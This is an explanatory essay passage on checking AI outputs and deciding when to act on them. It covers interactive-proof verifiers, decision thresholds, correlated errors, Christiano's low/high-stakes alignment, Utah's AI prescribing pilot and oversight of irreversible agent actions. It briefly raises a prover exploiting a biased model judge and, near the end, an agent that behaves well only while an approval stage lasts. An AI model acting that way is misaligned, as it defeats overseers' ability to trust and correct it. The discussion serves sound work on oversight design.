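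In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to keep part of the guarantee when a person does the checking. The person questions a language model's claim in small steps, accepts it after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. If there are known limits on how often each check passes a false claim and on the person's own error rate, the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model answers.

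Adding checks catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones if the reviewer can make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer uses checks like Freivalds' and makes a mistake in 2% of them. After five rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most 0.52^5, or 3.8%, and a true one with probability 0.98^5, or 90%. After twenty rounds, a false claim survives with probability at most about two in a million, but the reviewer rejects about a third of true claims.

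The method also depends on finding checks that are likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who tests a conference schedule against randomly chosen requirements. If one requirement out of 20 fails, each draw has a one in 20 chance of finding it. The organizer would need 59 draws to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so checking all 20 would be quicker. Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They also assumed the figures for how demanding each check is in their example where five small checks succeed and one large check fails.

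In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) treat human judgement as the standard of correctness and try to use as little of it as possible. Their example is a long legal contract that would take an expert too long to read in full. They model the task as a computation that consults an expert many times. The computation is robust if its result stays the same when a small share ε of the expert's answers change. They prove that a verifier can check the result of a robust computation with far fewer consultations. The number of consultations grows roughly with 1/ε instead of with the length of the document.

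Without such a condition, an efficient check is impossible in general, because if the result depends on every answer, the checker has to check every answer. A contract that one bad clause can ruin looks like such a case. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several experts and taking the majority view. That would make the result less sensitive to one expert's mistake, but somebody would still have to look at the bad clause.

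### Verifiers that are themselves models

A language model can act as a verifier and examine claims that nobody knows how to formalize. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts learned verifiers like this with the hand-written ones that Self-Proving models use. People can prove a hand-written verifier's soundness error, but they have to measure how often a learned one accepts wrong answers, which gives another average over test cases.

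In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to graduate-level science questions by breaking each argument into a few smaller claims. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, challenged the least convincing claim and then accepted, rejected or asked again. Sonnet's answer passed without revision on 77% of the questions, and 84.2% of those answers were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, the accepted answers were right 97.6% of the time but covered only 43% of the questions.

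This makes the verdict a useful signal for deciding when to abstain, much like a good confidence score, but it is just as fragile. With weak pairs of models, the signal disappeared or even reversed on the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, so acceptance no longer favoured right answers. Sedoc and colleagues state that the guarantees of interactive proofs don't carry over to their method. Checking medical statements against a database also lacks such guarantees, although no model gives the verdict. It caught about 92% of the harmful content in the poisoning experiment by Alber and colleagues, but that rate describes the errors in that experiment and does not bound the risk for a new one.

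Averages are an especially poor guide when the prover can choose its argument. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour answers because of their length or position, or because the judges wrote them, and a prover could exploit this. Suppose a learned verifier accepts 5% of wrong arguments. If a prover can submit 100 different wrong arguments, and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is accepted is 99.4%. With 20 rounds of Freivalds' check, the chance of a false acceptance in 100 attempts is at most about one in 10,000.

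## Deciding whether to act on one output

Few outputs can be checked as reliably as a matrix product. Someone who gets medical advice from a model, or a proposed command from an agent, usually has to decide whether to act on it while it may still be wrong. How sure she needs to be depends on what she would gain by acting on a right output and lose by acting on a wrong one.

### The threshold for action

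Let p be the probability that the output is right, G the gain from acting on it if it is right, and L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong. Both G and L compare acting with not acting. The expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)L.

Acting is worthwhile when this is above zero. Rearranging gives p(G + L) > L, so the condition is

p > L / (G + L).

| Loss compared with gain | p must exceed |
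|---|---|
| One twentieth | 4.8% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 90.9% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |
| 1 million times | 99.9999% |

The threshold can be very low. About 6% of the women with the top score in the Norwegian data had cancer, so recalling one of them is worthwhile if the benefit of finding a cancer is more than about 15 times the harm of a false alarm. Under this rule, the two doctors Durán and Jongsma imagine could trust the same sepsis warning and still act differently if they disagree about how much harm unnecessary antibiotics would do.

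In the formula, p is the probability for this particular case, given everything the user knows about it. Suppose an agent's routine commands are right 99.99% of the time and its unusual ones 95% of the time. If the engineer is 90% sure that the next command is routine, then

p = 0.9 × 99.99% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.5%.

If a mistake would do 1,000 times as much harm as a success would do good, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 99.9%. The agent's success rate on unusual commands is too low to meet that threshold. Yet if only one command in 100 is unusual, its overall success rate is 99.94%, which would pass. When the threshold is this high, a small doubt about whether a command is routine can matter more than the error rate on routine commands.

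A user who knows only the average, and nothing specific to her case, has to use the average as p. Usually she knows more. If her case belongs to a recognisable kind that has no record of its own, she can at least work out the lowest success rate for that kind that is consistent with the average. An average of 99.95% is above the 99.9% threshold, but if cases like hers make up one in 100, as many as 5% of them could go wrong. By the rule of three, she would need about 3,000 tests on cases like hers, with no failures, to show that they meet the threshold.

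She can also check the output before deciding. Suppose a check costs c and always reveals whether the output is right. If she would otherwise act, the check saves her (1 − p)L on average, because it prevents the loss whenever the output is wrong. If she would otherwise refuse, it gains her pG on average, because it lets her use the outputs that are right. The check is worthwhile if it saves or gains her more than c. For a command with a 99.99% chance of being right and a possible loss of $1 million, a perfect check is worth up to $100, and a message to the colleagues who share the machines costs much less. A reviewer who misses errors or rejects right outputs is worth less than a perfect check.

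### Peirce's card puzzle

The threshold rule weighs outcomes by their probabilities, but only one of those outcomes will happen. In 1878 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked why probabilities should guide a choice that someone makes only once. He imagined a man who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, and the other has the reverse. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one everlasting misery.

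He should obviously choose the mostly red pack, but Peirce had trouble explaining why. He defined probability as the frequency with which a kind of inference turns out right in the long run, and this man draws only once. If he draws the black card, the odds that favored red don't help him. Ordinary people face the same problem to some extent, because everyone makes a limited number of choices, and their results may not match the odds.

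Peirce answered that people can reason well about chances only if they care about more than their own fate. The man should think of himself as part of an unlimited community whose members all face risks, and choose as he would want all of them to choose. Peirce thought even a selfish man could do this, by seeing what someone who cared equally about every case would do and doing the same.

This answer suits a hospital, which is responsible for thousands of patients. It is less convincing for the man with the cards. The philosopher Hilary Putnam doubted that such a man would choose the red pack for the sake of other people's draws. He concluded that the obligation to follow the odds is basic and doesn't depend on the long run or on anyone else's welfare.

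A rival answer treats probability as the confidence a person should have about one case. The man can then justify his choice without imagining any other draws. Suppose he will take the card at some position, from 1 to 26, in whichever pack he chooses. If he has no idea where the odd cards lie, he loses nothing by supposing that the packs are arranged like this:

| Position | Mostly red pack | Mostly black pack |
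|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red |
| 2 | Black | Black |
| 3 to 26 | Red | Black |

At every position, the mostly red pack gives him a card at least as good as the other pack's, and at 24 of the 26 positions it gives him a better one. The argument assumes that he considers every position equally likely, but not that he or anyone else will draw again.

The card argument is simple because both packs offer the same two prizes. The threshold rule also requires comparing gains and losses of different sizes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will choose as if maximising an expected value, even in a single decision. One condition is that the person can rank any two outcomes. Critics doubt that people always can. For example, a patient comparing a longer life with the loss of both breasts may be unable to give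 the numbers the formula requires.

Peirce remained wary of applying probability to single cases. In a lecture, *MS 472 (1903)*, he accepted that a nervous passenger should board a steamer because only one voyage in thousands ends in serious harm. But he called it "a serious error of logic" to say that the theory of chances itself teaches what is wise in an individual case. Later, in *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances* (reprinted 1978), he explained probability through a "would-be", a disposition comparable to a habit. A die can have such a disposition even if nobody throws it more than once, so this account comes closer to stating a fact about a single draw.

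Appealing to an AI's dispositions doesn't solve the reference class problem, because an AI may be disposed to be right on one kind of case and wrong on another. If Peirce's man glimpsed a black corner on the card he was about to draw, he would be foolish to rely on 25 of the 26 cards being red.

### When an average justifies acting on every output

Someone who sets a policy can often ignore differences between cases that nobody can recognise in advance. Let a be a system's success rate over all the cases the policy covers. If G and L are the same in each case, acting on all n outputs has an expected total value of

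n × [aG − (1 − a)L].

The chance of success may vary greatly from case to case, but the total depends only on the average. A hospital can therefore be right to follow a system whose average is above the threshold, although it would do better to exclude any kind of case on which the system is known to fail. If some errors do more harm than others, the hospital also has to weigh each error by the harm it does.

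The policy also needs to cover many decisions, each risking only a small, repairable loss. With few decisions, one bad result can outweigh all the good ones. A loss large enough to end the activity may leave no later gains to make up for it. Suppose each of an agent's actions has a 0.1% chance of destroying the business that uses it. However much the business earns from a typical action, it has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 actions and a 5% chance of surviving 3,000. Peirce similarly argued that gamblers and insurance companies will eventually meet a run of losses they can't survive.

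Large numbers protect a hospital or business only if errors don't come all at once. Let e be the chance that any one output is wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between errors in any two outputs. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the outputs are always right or wrong together. Each error has a variance of e(1 − e), and each pair of errors has a covariance of ρe(1 − e). Adding these up for n outputs and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed error rate:

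variance = e(1 − e) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ].

As n grows, the 1/n term shrinks toward zero but the ρ term does not, so the variance never falls below ρe(1 − e). The table shows the typical distance (the standard deviation) between the observed error rate and an expected rate of 1%.

| Correlation between errors | Over 10,000 outputs | Over 1 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |
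| 0.01 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.1 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |

With a correlation of just 0.01, a million outputs give no more protection against a bad total than about 100 independent ones.

A correlation of 0.01 can easily arise when everyone uses the same model. Suppose the model is wrong 0.9% of the time in a normal week, but one week in 100 a faulty update raises this to 10.9%. The long-run error rate is still 1%, and the correlation between errors in the same week is exactly 0.01. If 100 hospitals all used this model, a faulty update would raise their overall error rate about twelvefold that week, but it would hardly change that rate if they used different products with unrelated faults. A reusable attack can have a similar effect.

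Correlation between errors makes no difference to a single patient's risk when she doesn't know whether the model is making many errors that week. If the total loss were just the sum of individual losses, correlation wouldn't change the expected total either. But a hospital that can cope with ten unnecessary biopsies a week may not cope with 120, and it can't borrow staff from neighbours that have the same problem. Correlated errors are easier to notice, though, and a single correction may fix them everywhere. Whether this helps depends on how much harm the model does before it is corrected.

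### Low-stakes and high-stakes alignment

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such a situation, no AI system can corrupt its own training or seize resources before people correct it.

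Christiano makes this precise with a bound. Let M be the most that any one decision can change the total value of what happens, and let k be the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. (Christiano writes ρ for M, but it has nothing to do with correlation.) Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more, compared with an aligned system, than a constant multiple of

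M × k × √T.

The total loss may grow, but the loss per decision shrinks. With M = 1, k = 100 and the constant set to 1, the limit on loss is 1 unit per decision over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 units per decision over 100 million. The guarantee is useful only if M × k, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Under these conditions, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. When the input distribution changes, the system may behave badly until they retrain it on the new cases, but its mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of learning covers only problems simpler than training neural networks. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks, but doesn't prove it.

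Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes," where one decision, or a few made before anyone can respond, could do unacceptable harm. Average performance isn't enough in these cases. The engineer's decision about the shared machines is high-stakes for her company in this sense, even if it doesn't threaten the world.

Wide use can turn small decisions into a high-stakes situation, because k is the number of decisions that all copies of a model make before a correction. The research notes *low vs high stakes alignment* suggest a retraining delay of one to three months. At a billion queries a day, a model would give 30 to 90 billion answers in that time. Developers can withdraw a model much faster than they can retrain it, but only if they notice the problem.

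The bound assumes that developers can judge how good each decision was, but they may not notice the bad ones. If people approve outputs that only look right, retraining will reinforce the mistakes. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

A pilot that began in Utah in autumn 2026 comes close to a low-stakes design. Adults complete a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and Nolla Health's app can then issue a first prescription for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), the app can choose only among preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe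 acne.

These limits keep L small, since a patient whose skin reacts badly can usually stop using the cream. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. If every disagreement were an error and the app were right 96% of the time, acting on each recommendation would be justified as long as the harm from an average error was less than 24 times the benefit of a good prescription. That condition seems plausible for acne creams but not for chemotherapy.

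The pilot relaxes its oversight as the number of patients grows. The last column below gives the chance that the cases physicians review include at least one example of a problem that affects one patient in 1,000.

| Patients | What physicians do | Chance of seeing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 10% |
| Up to the 500th | Review every case afterwards | 33% |
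| After the 500th | Review a sample | 10% for every 100 cases reviewed |

Accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the middle stage and a weekly sample after it. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports reviews at least weekly and then a 10% sample each month. It adds that two physicians must independently approve each of the first prescriptions, and that a physician will continue to review every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

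Having physicians approve prescriptions in advance can stop a bad one before it does harm, if they recognise it. It also tests for common faults. To move to the next stage, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians would agree with only 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, the app would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions, compared with 79% if they would agree with 96%. But even if none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

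Reviewing cases afterwards can reveal harms that a physician reading a prescription can't see, such as a skin reaction two weeks later, but it can't protect the first patient who suffers one. Even if all 500 patients avoid serious harm, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%. Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, is more cautious. Physicians there review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If none of those 1,250 patients suffered serious harm, the upper limit would be 0.24%. The larger number makes sense because the drugs treat conditions such as diabetes and depression, where a mistake could do more harm.

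A sample is good at detecting correlated errors. If a faulty update raised the share of bad prescriptions from 1% to 11%, a physician who read 100 cases would expect to find about 11 bad ones instead of one. But with a 10% sample, any isolated error has a 90% chance of going unread. The review of side effects and escalations catches some of these, but only when someone notices that something is wrong. If the app mistook an early skin cancer for acne, there might be no side effect to report for months.

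The state has also made the company bear some of the cost of errors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla Health fully responsible for monitoring the app and forbids it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore has a reason to consider patients' losses when it decides how reliable the app must be.

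### Overseeing an agent's irreversible actions

The first stage of Utah's pilot would suit an AI agent whose actions nobody can undo, provided the reviewer can judge them before they happen. The later stages wouldn't, because they allow some errors, which are corrected afterwards. A physician can tell a patient to stop using a cream, but an engineer who learns a week later that an agent deleted a database can't restore it without a backup.

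Before a company could relax its oversight of such actions, it would have to limit the damage in some other way. It could restrict the agent to a list of permitted actions whose worst results it could tolerate, as Utah does with the preapproved treatments. It would also have to limit how many of these actions all copies of the agent could take in total before someone noticed a fault, since correlated errors could otherwise cause all the harm it had planned to tolerate at once. Where even one error would do too much harm, the company would need to keep requiring approval in advance or use a machine check with a proven error limit.

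The company would need a longer record as well. If the loss from a mistake were 1,000 times the gain from a successful action, it would take about 3,000 clean approvals on similar actions, rather than 100, to put the error rate below the threshold. If the loss were a million times the gain, it would take about 3 million. The record would also have to remain relevant after reviewers stepped back. A new version of the model might fail on different cases, and an agent that recognised the approval stage could behave well until it ended. Such behaviour is less of a risk in the acne pilot, because its app can only choose from a short list of treatments.

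Sometimes the easiest solution is to make the action reversible. Instead of having the agent kill the processes on the shared machines, the engineer could have it pause them, a few at first, and give her colleagues time to object. If that reduced the possible loss from 1,000 times the gain to twice the gain, she would need to be 67% sure that the command was right, instead of 99.9%.
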